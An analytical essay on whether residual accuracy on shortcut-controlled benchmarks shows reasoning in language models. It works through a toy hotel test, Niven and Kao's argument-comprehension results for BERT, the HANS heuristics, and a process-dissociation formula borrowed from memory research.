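# What accuracy above chance on shortcut-controlled benchmarks shows about reasoning

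## Shortcuts, controlled test variants and the accuracy that remains

Researchers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Developers often present high accuracy as evidence that a model can reason, but a model can also answer correctly from memory, if the question or a closely related one appeared in its training data, or by using some regularity in the way people wrote the questions. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy alone does not show which of these produced the answers. Researchers can test whether a model relied on a suspected regularity by building a second version of the benchmark in which that regularity no longer helps. Scores usually fall on the second version, but often by less than they would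 if the model had relied on the regularity alone, and it is unclear what the remaining accuracy shows.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with two facts and a proposed conclusion, and the model has to answer yes or no to whether the conclusion follows. In one item, the facts are that every guest at the hotel has a key and that Tom has no key, and the conclusion is that Tom is not a guest. The right answer is yes. In another, the facts are that every guest has a key and that Tom has a key, and the conclusion is that Tom is a guest. The right answer is no, because the cleaner may have a key too. The word "not" happens to appear in 400 of the 500 conclusions that follow, but in only 100 of the 500 that don't.

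A program that answers yes whenever it finds "not" in the conclusion, and no otherwise, gets 400 items right in each half, or 80% overall. Deleting the facts would not change its answers, because it never uses them. A language model that also scores 80% does as well as this program, but also as well as a reasoner who uses the facts and carelessly gets one item in five wrong.

To separate the two, someone rewrites the test so that "not" appears in 250 of the conclusions that follow and 250 of those that don't. The program's score falls to 50%, while the careless reasoner's stays at 80% if the rewritten items are no harder. Suppose the model scores 62%.

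The word "not" in this test is a *cue*, a feature of an item that correlates with the right answer without determining it. Answering from it is a *shortcut*, a strategy that uses cues or recall instead of working out what the task asks. The rewritten test is a *controlled variant*, a version of the benchmark built so that a named shortcut no longer yields right answers. The *drop* is the accuracy on the original minus the accuracy on the variant, here 18 points. The *residual accuracy* is the amount by which accuracy on the variant exceeds a stated baseline.

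There are two baselines to choose from. The *chance level* is the expected score of a guesser who ignores the item, and the *shortcut-predicted score* is what a system would get if it used only the named shortcut. On the rewritten test both are 50%, so the model's residual accuracy is 12 points either way. They come apart on *conflict items*, the items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose the model has one accuracy, *a*, on items where "not" points the right way and another, *b*, on conflict items, and that both stay fixed across the tests. The original has 800 items of the former sort and 200 conflict items, and the rewritten test has 500 of each, so

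0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 80% and 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 62%,

which gives *a* = 92% and *b* = 32%. On a variant made up only of conflict items, the model would therefore score 18 points below chance and 32 points above what the shortcut predicts. A residual accuracy without a named baseline means very little.

### Why a fresh set of questions is not enough

Such cue words occur in real data. One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that a model might label any input containing "not" a contradiction, because the word appears often in the contradictions of the standard training sets.

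*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) defines two quantities that determine how useful such a word is as a cue in a test where each item offers two candidate answers. A cue *applies* to an item if it occurs in one candidate and not in the other. If a cue applies to α of the *n* items and points to the right answer in *c* of those, its *productivity* is *c*/α and its *coverage* is α/*n*. With *m* possible labels, a cue is useful when its productivity exceeds 1/*m*.

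Each item in the hotel test has only one conclusion, but the measures still work if "applies" means that the word is present. "Not" occurs in 500 of the 1,000 conclusions, a coverage of 0.5, and the right answer is yes in 400 of those, a productivity of 0.8 against a threshold of 0.5. The absence of "not" predicts no with the same coverage and productivity, so the program reaches 80% on the whole test by using both cues. The rewriting leaves the coverage at 0.5 but lowers the productivity to 0.5, so the word no longer helps predict the answer.

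Another thousand items from the same author would not have exposed the program, because the same habit would have shaped those items too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of a shortcut on this point. Some decision rules work only on the training examples, while others also work on new examples from the same source. A rule of the second kind is a shortcut if it fails when the test differs systematically from the training data. The paper calls the rule that keeps working the *intended solution*.

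Their toy example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners and are smaller. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each separate the two perfectly, so no amount of data from the same source can show which of them the network uses. Testing it with the shapes moved around rules out position but not pixel count, so a network that passes might still not use shape at all.

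### Three ways to disable a shortcut

A test builder can choose items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so that a system using only the shortcut would score zero on them. HANS, the test set of McCoy and colleagues, contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly answer that the first sentence entails the second.

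The builder can instead make the cue uninformative by mirroring it across both labels. Niven and Kao do this for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a model picks the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" needs the assumption that other search engines do not redirect to Google. An added copy changes the claim to "Google is a harmful monopoly", which needs the assumption that they all do. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so the shortcut-predicted score is at chance for every word in the assumptions, including cues that nobody has spotted. Patterns that span claim and assumption can still predict the answer. In this pair, a rule that matches a "not" in the claim with a "not" in the assumption would choose correctly both times.

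The remaining option is to change the content or the rules so that a remembered answer fails. For example, 7 + 5 is 12 in base ten and 13 in base nine. Someone who knows how to carry can work out both answers, while someone who has only memorised sums will say 12 both times. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such tasks *counterfactual*, meaning that the reasoning procedure stays the same but an assumption behind it changes. GSM-Symbolic, a set of variants of school mathematics problems, keeps the rules and changes details such as the numbers.

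This last kind of control is less certain than the other two. Anyone can read the test to check whether an item conflicts with a heuristic or mirrors a cue, but outsiders mostly cannot inspect a model's training data to check whether it included base-nine sums. Wu and colleagues expressly do not claim that their changed conditions are absent from that data, only that they differ from the usual ones.

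### Explaining an ability away

If the one-word program accounts for everything the model did on the hotel test, then the model only seemed to be able to tell which conclusions follow. Philosophers call this kind of position an error theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, an error theorist about morality holds that people try to state truths when they make moral judgements but systematically fail, because nothing in the world would make those judgements true. The entry compares this with an atheist's view of the claim that God loves you. Daly and Liggins (2010), in *In Defence of Error Theory*, extend the idea to any subject. On their definition, an error theorist about a discourse holds that none of its sentences is true, leaving aside those that are only trivially true. They think everyone should be an error theorist about astrology.

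Daly and Liggins's definition concerns only what is true, not why anyone believed otherwise. For benchmarks, why people believed otherwise is most of what matters, so *error theory* here means a claim that attributions of some property are mistaken, together with an explanation of why the property seemed to be there. The explanation matters in ethics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if an opponent of objective morality can plausibly explain why people would take morality to be objective even if it weren't, the oddness of denying that it is objective stops counting against the denial. J. L. Mackie, who defended a moral error theory in 1977, traced the mistake partly to people's tendency to project their own attitudes onto the world, according to the encyclopedia's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*.

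An error theory about a model's ability has a narrower target, usually one model and one ability, but it must meet a stricter standard. It has to account for the full score that made the ability seem real. If that score is 80%, "the model always goes by the word 'not'" explains it, but "the model sometimes goes by the word 'not'" does not. The same explanation must also predict the model's score on the controlled variant. If it accounts for all the evidence, it explains the ability away. If the model scores 62% on the variant, where the word alone predicts 50%, the critic has a *partial error theory*, which explains away only some of the evidence.

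### The argument from the remaining accuracy to an ability

Someone who thinks that the unexplained part shows a real ability can argue like this:

1. Critics offer a named shortcut as the explanation of a model's score on the original benchmark.
2. The controlled variant disables that shortcut.
3. The model's score on the variant exceeds the score that the shortcut predicts.
4. So something other than the shortcut contributes to the model's correct answers.
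5. The best explanation of that contribution is that the model has some degree of the ability.
6. So the ability is not wholly an illusion.

Wu and colleagues make much the same inference in one step. They argue that scoring above random under changed rules suggests some degree of the ability the task is meant to test.

Experiments can provide evidence about premises 1 and 2. A shortcut may work on a benchmark without a given model using it, but a researcher can test whether the model does by removing the part of each item that a reasoner would need. Niven and Kao trained models on the candidate assumptions alone, without the claim and reason that a reasoner would have to connect. The equivalent for the hotel test would be to show the conclusions without the facts. Whether a variant disables the shortcut depends on how its builders made it and what else they changed by accident.

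Premise 3 is statistical. A guesser's score on 1,000 yes/no items has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, so 62% is more than seven standard errors above 50% and luck is not a plausible explanation. On a variant of 50 items, 62% means 31 right answers, and a guesser does at least that well about 6% of the time. The premise also needs a definite prediction to compare the score with, and the claim that "the model uses surface cues" is too vague to provide one.

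Step 4 then follows, but "something other than the shortcut" could be reasoning, a second cue, or memory of the test items. On a variant made up of conflict items, it could even be guessing, since a model that follows the shortcut most of the time and guesses otherwise will score above zero.

That leaves premise 5, which is an inference to the best explanation. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the opposite inference, which they call the robustness strategy. On this strategy, a model with a capability should do well on every type of task for which the capability suffices. If it fails on one such task, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere, and confidence in the capability should fall. Their example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. They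 reply that the inference works only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capability. Likewise, residual accuracy supports an ability only if no equally good explanation of the right answers is compatible with lacking it.

Geirhos and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system has the ability. They adapt the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for interpreting animal behaviour, so that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability where shortcut learning adequately explains what it does. By premise 3, the named shortcut does not adequately explain the variant score, so the rule only gives researchers a reason to look for another shortcut. There is real disagreement about how long they should look. A sceptic can always say that some further cue must be responsible, but until someone names the cue, this claim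 predicts no score and no variant could count against it.

The answer also depends on how "the ability" is defined. For Nwadike and colleagues, reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which what the search has found so far determines both which step to take next and when to stop. They distinguish it from memorisation, which is near-exact reproduction of text, and from comprehension, their term for learned associations that survive paraphrase and small changes. On these definitions, a model could keep much of its accuracy on a reworded variant without any reasoning, and they would look at the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Premise 5 is much easier to accept if an ability is just a disposition to answer correctly across a wide enough range of variants, because each success on a variant is then a small part of the ability itself.

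The conclusion, 6, is philosophical for the same reason. It is also weak, because it denies only that the shortcut explains everything, and the shortcut could still explain most of it. We can estimate how much it explains on the hotel test if we make the crude assumption that the model either follows the word "not", guesses, or works the answer out correctly on each item, in the same proportions for conflict items as for the rest. Accuracies of 92% and 32% then imply that it follows the word on 60% of items, guesses on 16% and works out 24%. But we have only assumed that the model works out the answers to that 24%. It would get the same scores if it used a second cue on those items that always pointed to the right answer.

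## When a shortcut explains an ability away completely

On the hotel test, the word "not" could account for most of the model's answers, so the critic had explained away only part of the model's apparent ability. To explain an ability away completely, a critic has to show that the shortcut works on the original benchmark, that the model uses it, that it accounts for the whole original score, and that the model scores no higher than the shortcut predicts on a variant where the shortcut no longer works.

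A complete account should also explain why the ability seemed to be there, as Mackie's appeal to projection did for morality. Grzankowski and colleagues ask for something similar with language models. They count it against a theory if it departs far from people's ordinary attributions of mental states, and they think an error theory of those attributions is one way to justify the departure. On a benchmark, people attribute the ability because of a score, so the critic should be able to explain how a cue unrelated to the ability came to correlate with the right answers.

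### How the cues got into the argument task

Niven and Kao's work on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task comes closest to showing that a shortcut explains an ability away completely. In this task, a model chooses the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. According to *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020), the task's builders took debates from a comment section of the *New York Times*, wrote two opposing claims for each, and had crowdworkers summarise readers' comments into reasons. Annotators then wrote the wrong assumption, which would make the reason support the opposite claim, and changed it as little as possible to get the right one.

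The easiest small change that reverses a sentence is to insert "not", and according to Rodrigues and colleagues, the annotators typically did this. Niven and Kao found that "not" occurs in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and that choosing the assumption with "not" is right in 61% of those. The annotators' habit is a good explanation of how a word with no bearing on argument comprehension came to predict the answers.

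But "not" by itself explains very little on the test items. There it has a coverage of 0.77 and a productivity of only 0.52, so a system that followed it wherever it applied and guessed otherwise would score

0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 51.5%.

BERT, a language model from 2018, scored up to 77%. Any shortcut that explains that score would have to be much larger, combining many patterns in the wording of the assumptions. Niven and Kao list a few other cues, such as "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and say there may be more sophisticated ones. They also found that "not" appeared in a smaller share of the items BERT most reliably got right than of the items two simpler models most reliably got right. Since they could not list every cue, they measured how accurate a model could be using all the cues together.

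### What BERT scored without the argument

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the task's 1,210 training items in 20 runs, each from a different random starting point. The best run scored 77.0%, three points below the average for untrained people. In five runs BERT failed to learn the task and scored close to chance, which pulled the mean down to 67.1%. Niven and Kao then repeated the training with parts of every item deleted. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the original test items, in per cent.

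| What BERT received | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and both assumptions | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Both assumptions only | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and both assumptions | 60.0 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and both assumptions | 53.2 | 50.3 | 73.2 |

BERT's best run scored 71.2% when given only the two assumptions, without an argument to complete. Adding the reason raised the best score by 3.8 points, and adding the claim instead raised it by 2.0. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71.2% to get 77.0%, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance.

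This sum is weak evidence. The test has 444 items, so the two gains amount to about 17 and 9 right answers, and each is a difference between the best runs of separately trained models. Adding them assumes that the two sets of extra right answers don't overlap and that a single model could get both. The same calculation with medians gives 67.5 − 10.1 − 17.2 = 40.2%, which is 31 points below BERT's score on complete items. The medians may be low because training failed more often on the incomplete items, so they don't necessarily show that the cues were weaker. Still, the decomposition works for the best runs and fails badly for the typical ones, which makes it a poor account of BERT's score.

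A more basic problem affects any test of this kind. Researchers remove part of each item and train a new model from scratch on what is left, a procedure described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). The new model is called a *partial-input baseline*. If it scores well, the benchmark can be solved to some extent with shortcuts. But because it is a different model, its score does not show how the model given complete items reached its answers. The 71.2% shows that a shortcut was available, though a model that understood the arguments could have got the same 316 items right.

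Feng and colleagues mainly warn against the opposite mistake of taking a low partial-input score as proof that a benchmark has no shortcuts. To show how this can go wrong, they plant a code word in each sentence of a pair in a natural language inference data set. If the first sentence contains A, the label is "entailment" when the second contains B and "contradiction" when it contains F. One code word alone doesn't reveal the label, so a model that sees only one sentence cannot exploit the code words, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding anything.

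They also found a natural example. A version of BERT that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1% on SNLI, a standard inference data set. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. In one item that the model then got right, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". People smile at cameras in similar training items, so "crying" and "camera" together suggest a contradiction.

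Partial-input scores often fall further below full-input scores than the six points in Niven and Kao's best runs. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, deleted the passages and questions from the training items of RACE-H, a reading test with four answer options. BERT then scored 45.3% on the complete test items, compared with 64.7% after normal training and 25% for guessing. Patterns in the options could therefore account for about half of BERT's accuracy above chance.

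The other half may not be comprehension. When Si and colleagues appended a scrambled string of words from the question and the wrong options to each passage, the normally trained BERT's accuracy fell to 34.5%, which suggests that the model relied heavily on matching words between passage and options. The partial-input score can't capture this matching, because matching requires the passage.

### Why a model that ignores the claim gets exactly half

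Niven and Kao tested the model that was given complete items on their mirrored set to find out how it chose its answers. In this set, each of the 444 test items has a copy with the claim reversed and the other assumption correct.

A model that ignores the claim and always gives the same answer to the same input will get exactly 444 of the 888 items right, or 50%. Everything it uses is identical in an original item and its copy, so it picks the same assumption in both and is right in only one. This is true however well it uses the rest of the item. If it got 77% of the originals right, it would get 23% of the copies right. Random guessing would score 50% only on average.

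On the mirrored set, BERT averaged 50.4% when given complete items, and its best run scored 53.3%. When given only the assumptions, its best run scored 50.2%, which is about two items above half, so a few pairs presumably differ in more than the claim.

We can work out what a score above half means by counting pairs. Let *p*₂ be the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right, *p*₁ the share in which it gets one right, and *p*₀ the share in which it gets neither. Then

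accuracy = *p*₂ + *p*₁/2 = 1/2 + (*p*₂ − *p*₀)/2,

because the three shares add up to 1. In the best run, BERT got both items right in about 29 more pairs than it got both wrong. In an average run the difference was about four pairs out of 444. Even the 29 are unremarkable if these results also come from 20 runs, since the best of 20 pure guessers would on average score about 53.1% on 888 items.

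By the same formula, a score of 50% doesn't prove that a model ignores the claim. It could change its answer in many pairs and get both items wrong as often as both right. Rodrigues and colleagues retested six systems from the 2018 competition that introduced the task. The winner, GIST, fell from 71.4% on the original test to 50.0% on the mirrored set, the same score as a system that ignores the claim. The runner-up fell to 46.6%, which is impossible for a system that ignores the claim. Its choice must have changed with the claim in at least 30 pairs, and it must have gotten both items wrong in more pairs than it got both right.

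If BERT had understood the original claims and been confused only by the reversed ones, it would have guessed on the copies, and a run with 71% on the originals would have scored about 60% overall. The actual scores were near 50%, so it must have got about 29% of the copies right, which means it mostly kept its choice after the claim had changed. This assumes that the runs still got about 71% of the originals right. Niven and Kao report only the combined scores, and the figure for the originals may have been lower because they used mirrored validation items to decide which stage of training to keep.

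The mirrored test therefore removes the need for the doubtful sum of best runs. It shows that BERT's right answers on the original test hardly depended on the claim, and understanding an argument requires considering what it argues for.

### Did BERT learn nothing?

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence very nearly supports this for the models they trained. It is much less clear that BERT couldn't have learned something from different training.

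Niven and Kao write that they trained BERT on the original items and used mirrored ones only for validation and testing, though in a table caption they describe the training items as mirrored too. A model can do well on the original items by picking up the annotators' habits. In a footnote, they add that training on items with negated claims leads to above-chance scores on the mirrored set. They attribute this to patterns that span claims and assumptions, such as a "not" in both, and they avoided the problem by giving the training and test items different distributions of these patterns.

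That explanation is plausible, but the footnote leaves both the score and a test of the explanation to a later paper. So the ability has been explained away completely only for BERT after one kind of training. After the other kind, some accuracy remains, which a second shortcut may explain.

Later models did better. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested nine models without any training on the task. For each item, they made two texts, each joining the reason and the claim to one of the assumptions, and took the text the model rated more probable as its answer. The large version of BERT scored 51.7% on the mirrored set. The large version of RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on far more text, scored 59.9%. By the formula above, the share of pairs in which it got both items right was about 20 percentage points higher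 than the share in which it got both wrong.

All nine models scored higher on the mirrored set than on the original one, where RoBERTa got only 54.3%. They therefore didn't show the drop from original to variant that people usually treat as the sign of a shortcut. A likely reason is that these models had no chance to learn that "not" tends to mark the right assumption in this data set. If they rated sentences with "not" as slightly less probable, the annotators' habit would have lowered their scores on the original items, and mirroring would have cancelled that effect.

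Zhou and colleagues still doubt that the models have deep common sense. They made small changes to items from this task and two others so that the right answer switched, and counted how often a model got both versions right or both wrong. RoBERTa's results matched in this way for only 29% of pairs when they added words and 44% when they replaced one, against 50% for guessing. It mostly gave the same answer before and after the change, as a model that ignores the claim does on the mirrored set.

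Training on the task raises the score much further. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained several models on the revised data set, apparently with mirrored training items as well. RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5% over five runs, while GPT-2, at about the same size, scored only 54.0%. People with relevant training scored 90.9%, but on the original items.

Branco and colleagues then repeated the partial-input experiments. RoBERTa's best run scored 83.1% with complete items and exactly 50.0% without the claim, which mirroring guarantees. Without the reason, it still scored 78.5%. They take this result as a strong indication of a shortcut, since the task is to connect the claim to the missing reason. They also used Niven and Kao's productivity and coverage to look for single words that give away the right answer, and found none strong enough. That search could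 not have succeeded on this task, because mirroring fixes the productivity of every word in the assumptions at exactly one half. If there is a shortcut, it has to involve the claim and the assumptions together.

Answering without the reason may not be a shortcut. Suppose someone sees only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and has to choose between assuming that other search engines redirect to Google and assuming that they don't. They can work out the answer from what they know about monopolies. This is less than the task asks for, because they never use the reason, but it takes much more than spotting a "not".

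Another result from Branco and colleagues helps to separate the two possibilities. They trained RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, and tested it on the mirrored argument items without training it on them. It scored 62.7%, close to the 59.9% that Zhou and colleagues got with no task training. Neither model could have learned the annotators' habits from this task's items, and Branco and colleagues found no overlap between the test items and the RoBERTa pretraining text collections they checked.

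So roughly 10 to 13 points above 50% don't depend on training on the task's own items. About 19 more appear only after that training. Those could come from learning the annotators' patterns or from better understanding what the task requires, and the scores alone don't show which.

### When an explanation makes an ability superfluous

Even a good explanation in terms of cues doesn't automatically remove the reason for believing in an ability. Grzankowski and colleagues examine debunking arguments, which hold that there is no need to attribute a mental capacity to a model because its training or mechanism already explains its behaviour. Such an argument requires that accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the one that cites the capacity (*Competition*), and that the debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it assumes less (*Better Explanation*).

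They argue that common debunking explanations fail the first condition. A language model's answers result from matrix multiplication, but human actions result from neural activity, and most people don't conclude from this that humans have no reasons for what they do. Training to predict the next word is also compatible with reasoning. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ...", a model may have to draw the inference.

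As for the second condition, assuming less is an advantage only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. The explanation that a model "only multiplies matrices" fits every possible output, so it doesn't help predict what the model will get right. By contrast, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, the claim that a model relies on superficial patterns predicts that small changes to a task will lower the score.

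BERT's case meets both conditions. If BERT chose by the wording of the assumptions, the claim made no difference to its choices. Comprehending the argument would require the claim to make a difference, so the two explanations cannot both be true of the same answers. On the mirrored set, BERT should score 50% if it relied on the cue, and well above 50% if it comprehended arguments well enough to score 77% on the originals. It averaged 50.4%, so we can choose the cue explanation without appealing to simplicity.

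The argument would have been far less decisive with only the partial-input result, because both explanations would have fitted the 77%. A critic would have had little reason beyond simplicity to favor one over the other.

A shortcut could explain away part of RoBERTa's 83.1%, depending on which ability is in question. If the ability is connecting a reason to a claim, a competing explanation is that RoBERTa ignores the reason, which could account for all but 4.6 points. But the 78.5% is again a partial-input score, so it shows only that a model can score that high without seeing the reason. Branco and colleagues had no variant in which ignoring the reason would lead RoBERTa to the wrong answer, as ignoring the claim does on the mirrored set.

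If the ability is instead to tell which assumption suits a claim, the 78.5% is what needs explaining. Branco and colleagues suggest "highly non-linear shortcuts" but don't name one. Without a specific shortcut, the suggestion would fit almost any score, which is also the weakness of the remark about matrices.

Naming a cue would fix that, but the cue might still explain RoBERTa's success on only some of the items. RoBERTa could match one "not" with another on some items and use what it learned about monopolies on others. Showing that it matched words on the first group would make the ability unnecessary as an explanation for those items only.

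## Chance level and the score a shortcut predicts

On the mirrored argument items, a model that ignored the claim would score 50%, the same as guessing, so comparing BERT with either baseline gave the same result. On half of HANS, the test set of McCoy and colleagues, the score predicted by the suspected shortcut is 50 points below chance. A model can therefore score far above that prediction and still be below chance, as on the hotel test's conflict items.

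### How HANS pulls the two baselines apart

Each item in HANS has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models learn three heuristics for this task from MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. A model using any of the three answers "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats part of the premise, but the heuristics differ in what counts as repeating.

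| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis | Right on | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
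| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

A complete clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run uses only words from the premise. The lexical overlap heuristic therefore predicts "entailment" for every item in HANS.

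For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, so half of the 30,000 items are entailed and the other half are conflict items. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis without using the premise, as it could with "The book read the student." They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical patterns, so that a model wouldn't fail just because a verb was unfamiliar.

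A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailed half, 0% on the conflict half and 50% overall. Random guessing also averages 50% overall, but it averages 50% on each half. On the conflict items, the score predicted by the shortcut is therefore 0%, while chance level is 50%.

Even the chance level depends on how a model guesses. Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", and McCoy and colleagues counted the last two as non-entailment because the difference was often unclear for their items. A model that guessed evenly among the three labels would get a third of the entailed items and two thirds of the conflict items right. A score of 60% on conflict items is therefore below chance for that model, but above the 50% expected from guessing evenly between entailment and non-entailment.

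### What BERT's right answers below chance show

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four scored at least 93% on the entailed items for each heuristic, but mostly scored under 10% on the conflict items. BERT, which did best overall, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the conflict items it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents.

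BERT's average accuracy over all of HANS was about 55%. The score from random guessing on 30,000 items has a standard error of 0.3 points, so BERT scored roughly 16 standard errors above chance overall, even though it got seven out of eight conflict items wrong.

BERT's accuracy also varied widely across types of conflict item. It got 39% right on conjunction items, such as the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 49% right when the hypothesis was a clause that followed "if", "unless" or a similar word in the premise. It got 0% right on items that swap subject and object, such as the table's example with the doctors and the lawyer.

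BERT's 39% on conjunctions is 11 points below chance but 39 points above the 0% that the overlap heuristic predicts. Those 39 points may not all reflect residual ability, because BERT seems to have answered "entailment" less often to conjunctions in general. It scored only 77% on the entailed ones, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" followed by "The secretaries saw the actors", while the other three models scored 100%. If BERT had answered "entailment" to a random 77% of all conjunctions, it would have got 23% of the conflict items right without any inference. Only the other 16 points suggest that it could distinguish the two kinds of conjunction.

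General reluctance can't explain the 49%. BERT got 100% on the matching entailed items, in which "The banker ran" follows from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors". Its answers must have depended on something that differs between the two sets, most obviously the words "because" and "if". But BERT scored 0% on items like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", which doesn't entail that the lawyer danced, so it wasn't simply rejecting every hypothesis when the premise contained "if". If BERT used a second cue, it was fairly specific, something like "the hypothesis repeats the words right after 'if'". Using that cue is fairly close to knowing that people who say "if the doctor resigned" haven't said that he did.

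On the swapped sentences there is no residual accuracy to explain, against either baseline.

The overlap heuristic also explains less of BERT's original score than these failures might suggest. It applies to 2,419 pairs in the MNLI training set and is right on 2,158 of them, which in Niven and Kao's terms is a productivity of 0.89 but a coverage of only 0.006. If MNLI's test pairs are similar, BERT needed something else for over 99% of them, even if it used the heuristic whenever it applied. A looser rule that treats "entailment" as more likely when a pair shares more words would cover more pairs, but HANS doesn't measure how much of the 84% it would explain.

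### How people did

McCoy and colleagues also gave items from HANS to people. Three linguists who didn't know the test averaged 97%, and 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, averaged 76%. The researchers excluded another 105 workers for getting at least one of ten easy control questions wrong.

The crowd workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that such workers reach on MNLI. Some of the sentences are hard for anyone reading quickly. But the workers scored 75% on the entailed items and 77% on the conflict items, so the heuristics don't seem to have caused their mistakes. A model could also average 76% by scoring 100% on one half and 52% on the other, and we would interpret that result very differently.

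### Separating inference from a default answer

The adjustment for conjunctions generalises. Suppose that a model infers the right answer on a share *R* of the items. On the rest it falls back on a default, answering "entailment" with probability *h*. If both numbers are the same for entailed and conflict items, then

accuracy on entailed items = *R* + (1 − *R*)*h*

accuracy on conflict items = *R* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *h*).

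Adding the two lines gives 1 + *R*, so

*R* = accuracy on entailed items + accuracy on conflict items − 1,

and *h* is the error rate on conflict items divided by 1 − *R*. A model with 95% on entailed items and 40% on conflict items has *R* = 0.95 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.35 and *h* = 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. On this account it works out about a third of the answers and says "entailment" to nearly all the rest.

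The model scored 92% and 32% on the hotel test, and the same calculation gave the estimate that it worked out 24% of the items. For BERT, *R* is 0.16 on the conjunctions and 0.49 on the clauses after "if". The crowd workers' scores of 75% and 77% give an *R* of 0.52 and an *h* of 0.48, as we would expect from people who understood about half of the items and guessed on the others.

When a test has equally many items of both kinds, *R* is twice the overall accuracy minus 1. Always answering "entailment", tossing a coin and guessing evenly among three labels all give an *R* of zero. So overall accuracy above 50% on HANS shows that a model's answers vary with the right label, which conflict accuracy alone doesn't show. To tell whether the model has a strong default, we need its accuracy on each kind of item separately.

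### Jacoby's version for human memory

Psychologists have used this algebra for decades. According to *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026), Larry Jacoby introduced it in 1991 to separate two reasons people recognise a word from an experiment. They may recollect seeing it, or it may just feel familiar.

In one of Jacoby's experiments, participants read some words and solved anagrams for others, then heard a further list. In one version of the test, they had to answer "old" to any word from earlier, and in the other, only to words they had heard. For a word they had read, recollection and familiarity both favour "old" in the first version. In the second, familiarity still favours "old", but someone who recollects reading the word will answer "new". The rate of "old" answers to read words in the first version minus the rate in the second therefore estimates recollection. Jacoby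 called this method process dissociation.

HANS has the same structure, because the heuristic and correct inference agree on the entailed items and disagree on the conflict items. An even closer parallel is a task in which people see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* subtracts the error rate on trials where racial bias favours the wrong answer from accuracy on trials where it favours the right one. The result is meant to measure how well people distinguish guns from tools, whatever their bias. This is the formula for *R*, with entailed and conflict items in place of the two kinds of trial.

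Jacoby assumed that recollection and familiarity are independent, meaning that a word is just as likely to feel familiar whether or not the person recollects it. Curran and Hintzman challenged this assumption when they found that estimates of the two were correlated. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over people or items can produce such correlations. Jacoby's best evidence was that some changes affect one estimate and not the other. Balota describes a review of 20 studies that compared, for example, full with divided attention and younger with older adults. On average, the recollection estimate differed by 0.24 between conditions or groups, and the familiarity estimate by 0.002.

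For a language model, independence would mean that the heuristic favours "entailment" equally strongly whether or not the model can infer the answer. Since *h* only affects the answers where inference fails, it describes the heuristic's strength in general only if independence holds. The estimate of *R* needs a different assumption, that *R* and *h* don't change between entailed and conflict items.

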